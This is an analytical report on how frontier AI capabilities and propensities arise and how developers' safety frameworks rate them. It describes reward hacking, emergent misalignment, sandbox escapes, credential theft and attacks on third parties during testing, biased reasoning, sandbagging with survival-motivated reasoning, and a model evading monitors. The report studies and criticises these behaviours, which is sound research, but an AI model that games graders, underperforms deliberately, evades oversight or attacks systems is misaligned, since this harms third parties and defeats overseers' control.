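Some of the evidence does favour him. Opus 5 falls furthest behind Mythos 5 at completing exploits, where he would expect practice to make the most difference because a developer can check automatically whether an exploit works. Mythos Preview also improved between its early version and the one that partners received, which suggests that something late in training mattered a great deal. Neither observation shows which tasks were used in training. Some people have also suggested that models learned to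 hack in flawed training environments that rewarded them for getting around badly designed tasks or checks.

Anthropic's general explanation probably covers more of the skill than Millidge allowed, but not necessarily all of it. According to Anthropic, general training was enough to bring a model close to the best at finding flaws and to produce working exploits in about half of the attempts on one test. Hacking practice could explain much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, or none of it. Either way, leaving out hacking tasks was not enough to keep Opus 5 below the level at which Anthropic thought it needed strong safeguards. Anthropic gave it nearly the same protections against misuse for hacking as Fable 5.

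Millidge forecast that developers of open models could probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability by around April 2027, about four months from now. In June, Epoch AI cited a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. That is little evidence for or against the forecast, because earlier models were already good at recognising flaws and Mythos Preview stood out for exploiting them. A better test would be an open model's results on ExploitBench, where it would have to reach about 9.9 of the 16 stages on average to match Mythos Preview.

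Opus 5 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within four months, apparently without training in hacking environments. This makes the forecast more plausible, because a developer of open models might reach the same level by improving its models' general programming ability. Millidge gave a different reason for the forecast. He thought other developers could catch up by rebuilding Anthropic's hacking environments. If open models do reach that level by April, outsiders will be able to find out how only if the developer releases its training data and tasks, as K2-Horizon's developer did.

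## When a deliberate training choice has effects nobody intended

Several experiments support a position between the two sides of the debate. In these experiments, a deliberate choice of training data or tasks caused an effect that nobody could have seen by reading the data. Even a complete list of a model's training tasks would not show everything the model had learned from them. The experiments mostly concern propensities rather than capabilities. The models could already write a threat or a harmful piece of advice, and training changed how readily they did so.

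### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program without mentioning security, and the answer was insecure code with no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar tasks. In conversations unrelated to code, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous or illegal advice, and praised Nazi ideology.

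To measure this, the team asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated how harmful each answer was, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them about 20 per cent of the time. The newer GPT-4.1, after the same kind of training, gave them about 50 per cent of the time.

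The team then varied the training data to find the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no similar effect, so training on code alone did not cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become harmful in general, while the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but users explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. The broad effect did not appear. Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples makes the difference, since it is malicious to slip flaws into a stranger's program but helpful to give a teacher the flawed examples they asked for. Checking only the code for flaws would not have distinguished the two datasets.

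Another group looked for a mechanism inside the models and found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger with training on insecure code and then became active in response to unrelated requests. If many kinds of bad behaviour share such a feature, training a model on one kind would strengthen the others. Betley and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

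They call the effect "emergent misalignment", using "emergent" for behaviour that is unexpected and found only in sufficiently large or able models. The "unexpected" part fits better than the size requirement, because other researchers later found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, though it generally became more common as models grew.

Stopping the training early enough to avoid the problem would have meant losing some of the coding skill a developer wanted. The team tested versions of one Qwen model every ten training steps and found that the models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in their wider behaviour after about 40 steps, but their coding performance kept improving after that. Changing the data works better. In one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure, and a little further training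 on harmless examples greatly reduced it.

The effect was therefore unintended and fairly easy to prevent, but hard to foresee, since it surprised even researchers in the field. The evidence is limited because most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic, and answers to eight questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

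A model can also pick up a trait from data that do not express it openly. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned models on the 14,927 resulting sequences, with the instruction removed. Some of these models gave harmful answers in words, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction, or when told to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

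Those sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, which an alert reader might have noticed. Other cases offer no such clue. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models picked up violent traits from other models through training data with no references to violence, and that scientists could not work out why. A liking for owls spread the same way. Developers who train on text from other models, as many now do, could therefore pass on traits that a search for violent words would miss.

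Accurate, harmless data can also have odd effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model began to behave like a person of that period in other ways too, asserting for example that a woman's place was in the home.

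None of these models gained a dangerous skill. But with capabilities too, inspecting training data does not reveal its effect. Developers found, for example, that training on computer code improved models' reasoning in ordinary language. Surprises may be more limited for capabilities, however, because a little further training can bring out a character from the pretraining data but cannot supply a specialised fact the model never learned.

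### Cheating that spread to attacks

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what else models learn from reward hacking, or cheating on training tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They think the result plausibly shows what Anthropic's ordinary training might produce without the company's work to prevent reward hacking.

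The model learned to cheat on its training tasks, and it also misbehaved well outside them. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version the team started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

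A further test by Anthropic helps separate a model's willingness to attack from its skill at hacking. The company simulated part of the July attack on Hugging Face and made the exploits simple, so that skill would matter little. An Opus model trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. Eight models with ordinary training, including some much better at hacking than others, never did.

Unlike the harmful answers in the insecure-code experiment, this misconduct appeared to occur only when there was a clear grader and a harmful option that would score well. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. OpenAI calls this pattern reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader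 will reward. Unfinished versions of several leading models already reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, without special prompting.

Bad behaviour thus spread to conversation in general after one kind of training, but mainly to graded tasks after the other. Someone who read both sets of training material could have seen the misconduct in each, but would have had no established way to predict how far it would spread.

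In ordinary training, developers choose a large collection of environments, and some turn out to be faulty. The Japanese outlet ITmedia, in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, reports that Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them. Anthropic had not intended any faults, but by checking it found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. In February it had undone three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking.

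Faulty environments may affect capabilities too. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* raises the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally trained their models to hack better. If so, the skill would be a by-product of tasks the developers chose.

The newest models cheat less. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios. Several other developers' models had rates above 10 per cent. Gray Swan points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if its choices were independent (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

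### Anthropic's search for a cause

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Many of the models were in security tests with their usual safeguards switched off. Some were online because of a configuration error, but the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately provided internet access in a test it ran, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

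Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. But eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic cautioned that reward hacking had not been confirmed as a cause of its own incidents and might not be the only one.

Anthropic later examined four incidents and was most concerned about one involving Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real, and continued its attack. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Anthropic searched its training process for a root cause and did not find one.

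The search turned up milder versions. In some training tasks, for example, Mythos 5 recognised a rule but broke it, reasoning that the tests would not check. Anthropic's classifier flagged 3.4 per cent of tasks early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late in it. If the environments had consistently rewarded this behaviour, the rate should have risen.

The behaviour closest to the incident was rarer. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training attempts, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were, and some were also faulty, with no way to reach the intended solution. Someone who read 1,000 attempts at random would have had a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). Most cases came from one group of computer-use tasks, so someone who already suspected those tasks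 would have found them much faster.

Anthropic had more success finding what reduces the behaviour. It builds some training environments to teach restraint, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early environments of this kind and one without. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

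Anthropic now considers this a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. The original comparison cannot establish that, because the version without the environments also had a new penalty for unnecessary questions. A later, more convincing experiment compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on a broader set of these environments, both starting from the same copy of the model saved partway through reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 in the starting copy, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the version with more of the environments. Another model graded these scores from simulated scenarios, so they are only a rough guide to behaviour on real systems.

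Biased reasoning had also become less common across Anthropic's recent models before the company was tracking it closely, apparently as a side effect of changes made for other reasons. OpenAI has produced broad improvements on purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training* reports that the company's researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests. Training on health conversations alone also reduced problems such as reward hacking.

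Anthropic therefore has evidence that its choice of environments affects the behaviour, but cannot explain where the behaviour came from. It also acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. Its testers had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

### Intent and foreseeability in the California lawsuit

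A developer can be responsible for an effect it did not intend if it should have foreseen that effect. Intent and foreseeability require different evidence. Someone who leaves a bonfire burning in dry, windy weather may not want to burn down a neighbour's barn, but could easily have expected that to happen.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks court orders, penalties and any profits from the alleged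 misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That statement concerns intent, and California could accept it and still win. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson says the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it hardly makes the danger less foreseeable.

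If abilities arise unplanned, it is hard to blame OpenAI for a particular act that nobody could predict. That is a good answer to the charge that the company planned the attack, but a poor one to the charge that it failed to prepare for surprises. The California Attorney General makes the second charge, alleging that OpenAI was well aware that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive actions to complete their tasks, yet left out safeguards while training and testing them. Anderljung and colleagues likewise used unpredictability to argue for stricter rules.

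The opposing view, that abilities follow from developers' choices, fits the state's case better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated" models that cheat on tasks and attack third parties. Training records could be important evidence. If they show that a model could complete many of its tasks only by escaping from a sandbox, OpenAI had a clear reason to expect escapes. But OpenAI could reply by citing the insecure-code experiment, in which Betley and colleagues could trace the harmful answers to their own choice of data but had not expected them.

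California may not have to settle where the models' hacking ability came from. Its main allegation is about the conditions of the test, and a company can know that a model is good at hacking without knowing why. OpenAI had been treating its models' hacking ability as potentially dangerous since February, five months before the attack.

### Foreseeing a type of harm and foreseeing an instance

Developers can also foresee more as research advances. Betley and colleagues' first results surprised the field in February 2025. Their January 2026 paper in *Nature* cited a study in which training on reward hacking had led to wider misconduct. A developer could have read that six months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Understanding AI, researchers had been publishing warnings about this kind of misbehaviour for more than a year, but critics dismissed their simulations as too contrived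 or simple to predict what would happen in the real world.

A developer can reply that it foresaw a type of harm but not the specific instance. California alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such a warning is not enough to predict which model will attack, whom it will attack or when, or that hundreds of agents will work together. Similarly, Anthropic had described both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but its tests still missed the severe cases.

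The strength of this reply depends on which precaution the developer left out. Developers need fairly specific knowledge to repair a particular flaw in a server or remove one harmful training task. But they can protect against a whole class of attacks by disconnecting a test from the internet and watching what the agents do, without having to predict the target. Anthropic itself believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The reply is therefore much stronger for faults in training than for faults in containment.

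California also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed more specific warnings, signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. Understanding AI, citing a talk by OpenAI researchers, reports that agents took over a server and crashed it about a week later. Staff wiped the server, fixed the flaws and resumed training, but did not notice that agents had been using the server to exchange messages. Within days the agents had broken in again. If the court accepts this account, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could have foreseen only the general type of incident, because the later escape repeated one that had just happened.

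The state's most striking figure comes from OpenAI, which told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They count as advance warning only if OpenAI knew about them before the July attack.

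## Sorting risks by capabilities measured after training

OpenAI's safety framework, like most others, classifies a model mainly by what the model can do in tests. The rating is the same whether the developer trained the ability on purpose or discovered it by accident, and whether or not the developer should have foreseen it. A court can take both intent and foreseeability into account.

### How the frameworks sort risk

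OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
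- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to undo it.

Each category has two capability thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development too. This version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026)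 reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still rating models by the April 2025 version's thresholds in September.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to the Opus 5 system card, a model at CB-1 can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. A model at CB-2 can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic weighs automated tests, probing by outside experts, third-party assessments and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. It bases its final decision on the capabilities of the version it plans to release and the trend across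 earlier copies.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching one. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

The European Union's Code of Practice, the broadest of these schemes, lists capabilities, propensities, and sources of risk outside the model, such as how the developer releases it and how closely people oversee it. But developers who sign the Code still depend on capability tests when they divide a risk into tiers, because they have to define the tiers by capability and make them measurable. They can also include propensities in the definitions.

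### One model from test score to safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming model that OpenAI trained to find software flaws, shows how a test score leads to a safeguard. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, concluded that each required the same three skills, and chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
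| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional-level security puzzles | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Planning and running a whole attack |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 90 per cent | Flaws in operating systems, which matter more |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Simulated networks | 12 of 15 passed | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

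GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's pass mark on all three tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short because it was not consistent enough, but that model scored 87 per cent on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models' scores differ by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The difference was larger on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15. OpenAI doesn't state the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how close either model came to being rated differently.

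The model passed all three tests, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. However, it had solved nothing in Irregular's more realistic scenarios, which was evidence against the rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions such as creating malware, and set up a monitor to check users' prompts and the model's outputs and commands. It sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then concluded that these measures reduced the risk enough.

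Judgement therefore entered both the rating and the decision that the safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The same test score could also lead to weaker protection if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, because OpenAI may then relax its requirements. It may do so only if relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and it publicly admits the change.

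### The case for relying on measurement

A developer can measure an ability without knowing where it came from, which is useful while researchers still disagree about how dangerous abilities arise. A hospital that loses its patient records to an attack suffers the same harm whether or not the attacker's model learned to hack by accident.

Testing a model after training also reveals abilities that arose as by-products, such as Opus 5's hacking skill. Anyone who rated Opus 5 by Anthropic's account of its training tasks would have expected it to be much worse at hacking. Anthropic knew to give the model strong protections because it had tested the finished version. If developers cannot predict abilities, as Anderljung and colleagues argue, they have little choice but to test for them.

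Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute can measure a model's hacking skill even when its training data are secret. They can also compare models from companies that use quite different methods, as long as they run the same test the same way. A regulator that had to inspect the data first would depend on each developer's cooperation, and even full access may not explain what a model does, as Anthropic's failed search for the cause of biased reasoning shows.

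These are good reasons to measure capabilities, but they assume that the measurements are sound.

### Why a low score may mean little

Weak elicitation is most dangerous when scores are low. A model that is able to break into a simulated network may still fail because of a poor prompt, unsuitable software or too few attempts, whereas a success shows that it has the ability.

OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each simulated network and counts one success as a pass. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts would have a 44 per cent chance of failing all 16 (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44) and being recorded as a failure. An attacker who could keep trying would almost certainly succeed eventually. The published results also do not rise steadily from model to model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two scenarios that the newer GPT-5.2-Codex failed.

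Safety training can also lower a model's score. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer 30 per cent of the time and so appeared less capable than the other models. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. The *Preparedness Framework* also calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

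A harder problem is that a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a research organisation, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning was about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model released in September, reports that Astra could underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This result shows what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But a developer relying on a low score now needs some evidence that the model did not underperform deliberately.

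Tests like OpenAI's are most useful for ruling out a danger, because a high score proves little. But ruling out a danger requires a low score, and poor elicitation makes low scores doubtful.

### Tests that run out

A test is saturated when models score so highly that their results no longer distinguish them. A pass mark can stop distinguishing models sooner, because they may all pass while their scores still differ. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts average 22.1 per cent, and Anthropic considers a model's performance notable if it matches them. Opus 5 scored 59 per cent, and even the cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 45.

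OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a harder test, ExploitBench, which involves turning known flaws into exploits. Opus 5 had averaged 10.1 of its 16 stages in July. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

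Experts then set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the user opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was its first Critical model.

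This is better evidence than a perfect score on an old test because it closely matches the definition of Critical. However, it is slower and more expensive to gather, and an expert investigation inside one company is harder for outsiders to repeat than a public benchmark, which they can run on several companies' models. As models improve, the most important ratings are likely to depend more on these investigations and less on scores that anyone can compare.

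### Whether a score measures the ability it names

Psychologists ask whether a questionnaire about anxiety really measures anxiety. They call this construct validity, and Kearns applies the idea to AI benchmarks. One standard method assumes that a model's score on a test comes from an underlying ability plus error:

x = λθ + ε.

Here x is the score, θ the ability, λ how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε the error. If scores on several mathematics tests rise and fall together across many models, a researcher can estimate the θ they share and call it mathematical ability.

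The difficulty is that larger models do better at almost everything. If children aged from 5 to 15 took tests of reading, drawing and running, their scores would rise together, mostly because of age. Kearns finds that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size in the same way. In his alternative method, size influences ability, ability influences scores, and each score can contain error. On results from a public leaderboard, this method fitted the data better than the standard psychological method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws.

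Kearns studied general benchmarks, so his results do not show that tests for dangerous capabilities have this fault. If those tests do have it, a biology rating and a hacking rating would give less separate information than two categories imply. The hacking results suggest that size does not fully explain scores in that category. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so the tests of those two skills must measure different things.

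Chemical and biological thresholds have a further gap between definition and test. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. Roughly,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with 2021 tools).

Most tests measure the model's own answers instead. Uplift trials come closer, but no company can let volunteers try to make a real weapon, and rare successes are hard to compare reliably. If 1 per cent of novices succeeded at some substitute task without the model and 3 per cent succeeded with it, a trial with 100 people in each group would produce, on average, one success without the model and three with it, a difference too small to rely on.

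Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 shows how much can depend on this gap. The company sets a mark for "notable" performance on each of its automated tests:

| Test | Relevant level | Mark for notable performance | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the expert average | 0.59 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |
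| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Passed |
| Predicting whether a harmless virus's shell will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because it is more capable than earlier models that the company had put at that level as a precaution. On both tests for CB-2, Opus 5 passed the first mark and performed about as well as Mythos 5, but Anthropic decided that Opus 5 had not reached CB-2. It regards these tests as early indicators that are necessary but not sufficient, much as OpenAI regards its hacking tests.

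Part of its evidence came from a more realistic task. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs the first time, after dropping the requirement to tell the two proteins apart, and none the second time. It repeatedly got stuck checking its own work.

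The task probably resembles real research more than the short tests do, and it revealed a difference that the short tests did not. But three runs are very few, and a better prompt or scaffolding might keep a model from getting stuck in self-checking. Anthropic says that drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus made opposite decisions in the same situation. Each had a model that had passed its early-warning tests without clearly meeting the definition of a dangerous level. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the higher rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, while Anthropic gave Opus 5 the lower rating because of what else it knew about the model. Either decision may have been right, but neither followed from the test scores alone.

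### Measuring after the money is spent

By the time a developer tests a finished model, it has already paid for the training and has a strong reason to release the result. Someone could also already steal the model, and it can do damage inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Some thresholds are late by design. OpenAI uses two signs that AI self-improvement has become Critical. One, which it calls a lagging indicator, is that a model has brought about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. The other, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, should come earlier.

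Astra was a test of the framework's rule that OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

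OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its safeguards before the final rating, as its framework requires for models it expects to reach Critical. But the final rating came after the largest run had resumed. If a rule takes effect when a company finishes measuring, the company has some control over when the rule applies.

The frameworks also encourage developers to add safeguards around a model rather than change its abilities. OpenAI states in the *Preparedness Framework* that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. That is reasonable for hacking, since defenders need the same skills as attackers. It is less obviously right for rare facts about dangerous pathogens, which O'Brien and colleagues largely kept out of a small model by filtering its training data. If a developer waits until after training to consider whether a model should have such knowledge, it is too late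 to filter the data.

### Categories that follow the tests

OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, so it can leave out a danger for lack of a good test. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but it cannot fully study them because much of the relevant information is classified. It moved both to its "Research Categories", which cover capabilities that it is still learning to assess or that could undermine its safeguards. Its other reasons for the nuclear decision include the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The Research Categories also include sandbagging and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

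Whether developers track a risk depends on more than whether they can measure it, as persuasion shows. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in almost 77,000 people, which is far more direct evidence than exists for biological weapons. OpenAI nevertheless dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks because the likely harms did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it handles them through its usage rules instead. The EU Code, however, requires developers to consider harmful manipulation. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the Code, that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk. Regulators can therefore require developers to consider a risk before good tests for it exist, which may push developers to create them.

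Propensities fit least well into a scheme of capability thresholds. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. Each model received a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one explicitly labeled as harmful. The safe tool always returned an error, and the researchers increased the pressure on the model, for example with a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because the tools supplied the dangerous abilities, a model needed no real skill at hacking or biology to make the harmful choice.

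Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 16 per cent of the time when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59 per cent when it sounded harmless, even though the warning was the same. Sehwag and colleagues found little connection between a model's general capability and its propensity for harm. These were 2025 models in artificial situations where the safe route never worked, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they show that two models with the same capability rating can behave very differently.

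OpenAI's newer models give a clearer example. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, according to OpenAI, even though it is much better at hacking. Astra therefore ranks higher on capability, as the more dangerous model in the hands of a criminal, while Sol ranks higher on propensity, as the more likely to attack without being asked. Anyone who used only one ranking would choose the wrong precautions for the other danger.

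The frameworks do partly account for this. OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users once a model is capable enough. One of Anthropic's categories covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide what they do. Anthropic says this category already applies to Opus 5, and considers the model's observed behaviour when estimating the risk. But in OpenAI's framework, a propensity usually matters only after a capability test has given cause for concern.

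### Testing earlier, leaving a margin and forecasting

Defenders of capability measurement can answer several of these objections by measuring sooner. Anthropic tests several copies of a model saved during training and reports the highest score from any of them. OpenAI can assess a copy during development if it forecasts a severe risk before release. If a dangerous skill grows gradually, such tests should reveal it in time to change course. They offer less protection if the skill appears between tests, as skills did in the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Testing sooner also doesn't fix weaknesses in the tests themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company in July revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

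Developers can also add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic does at CB-1. This works well when elicitation is weak, because the developer doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is. But some of the burden falls on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including work by people defending computer systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

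A wide margin also makes the categories less informative, because if a company treats every new model as High, the rating no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the right safeguards are in place. That holds until models approach the next threshold, which requires different safeguards, so the company has to measure precisely again.

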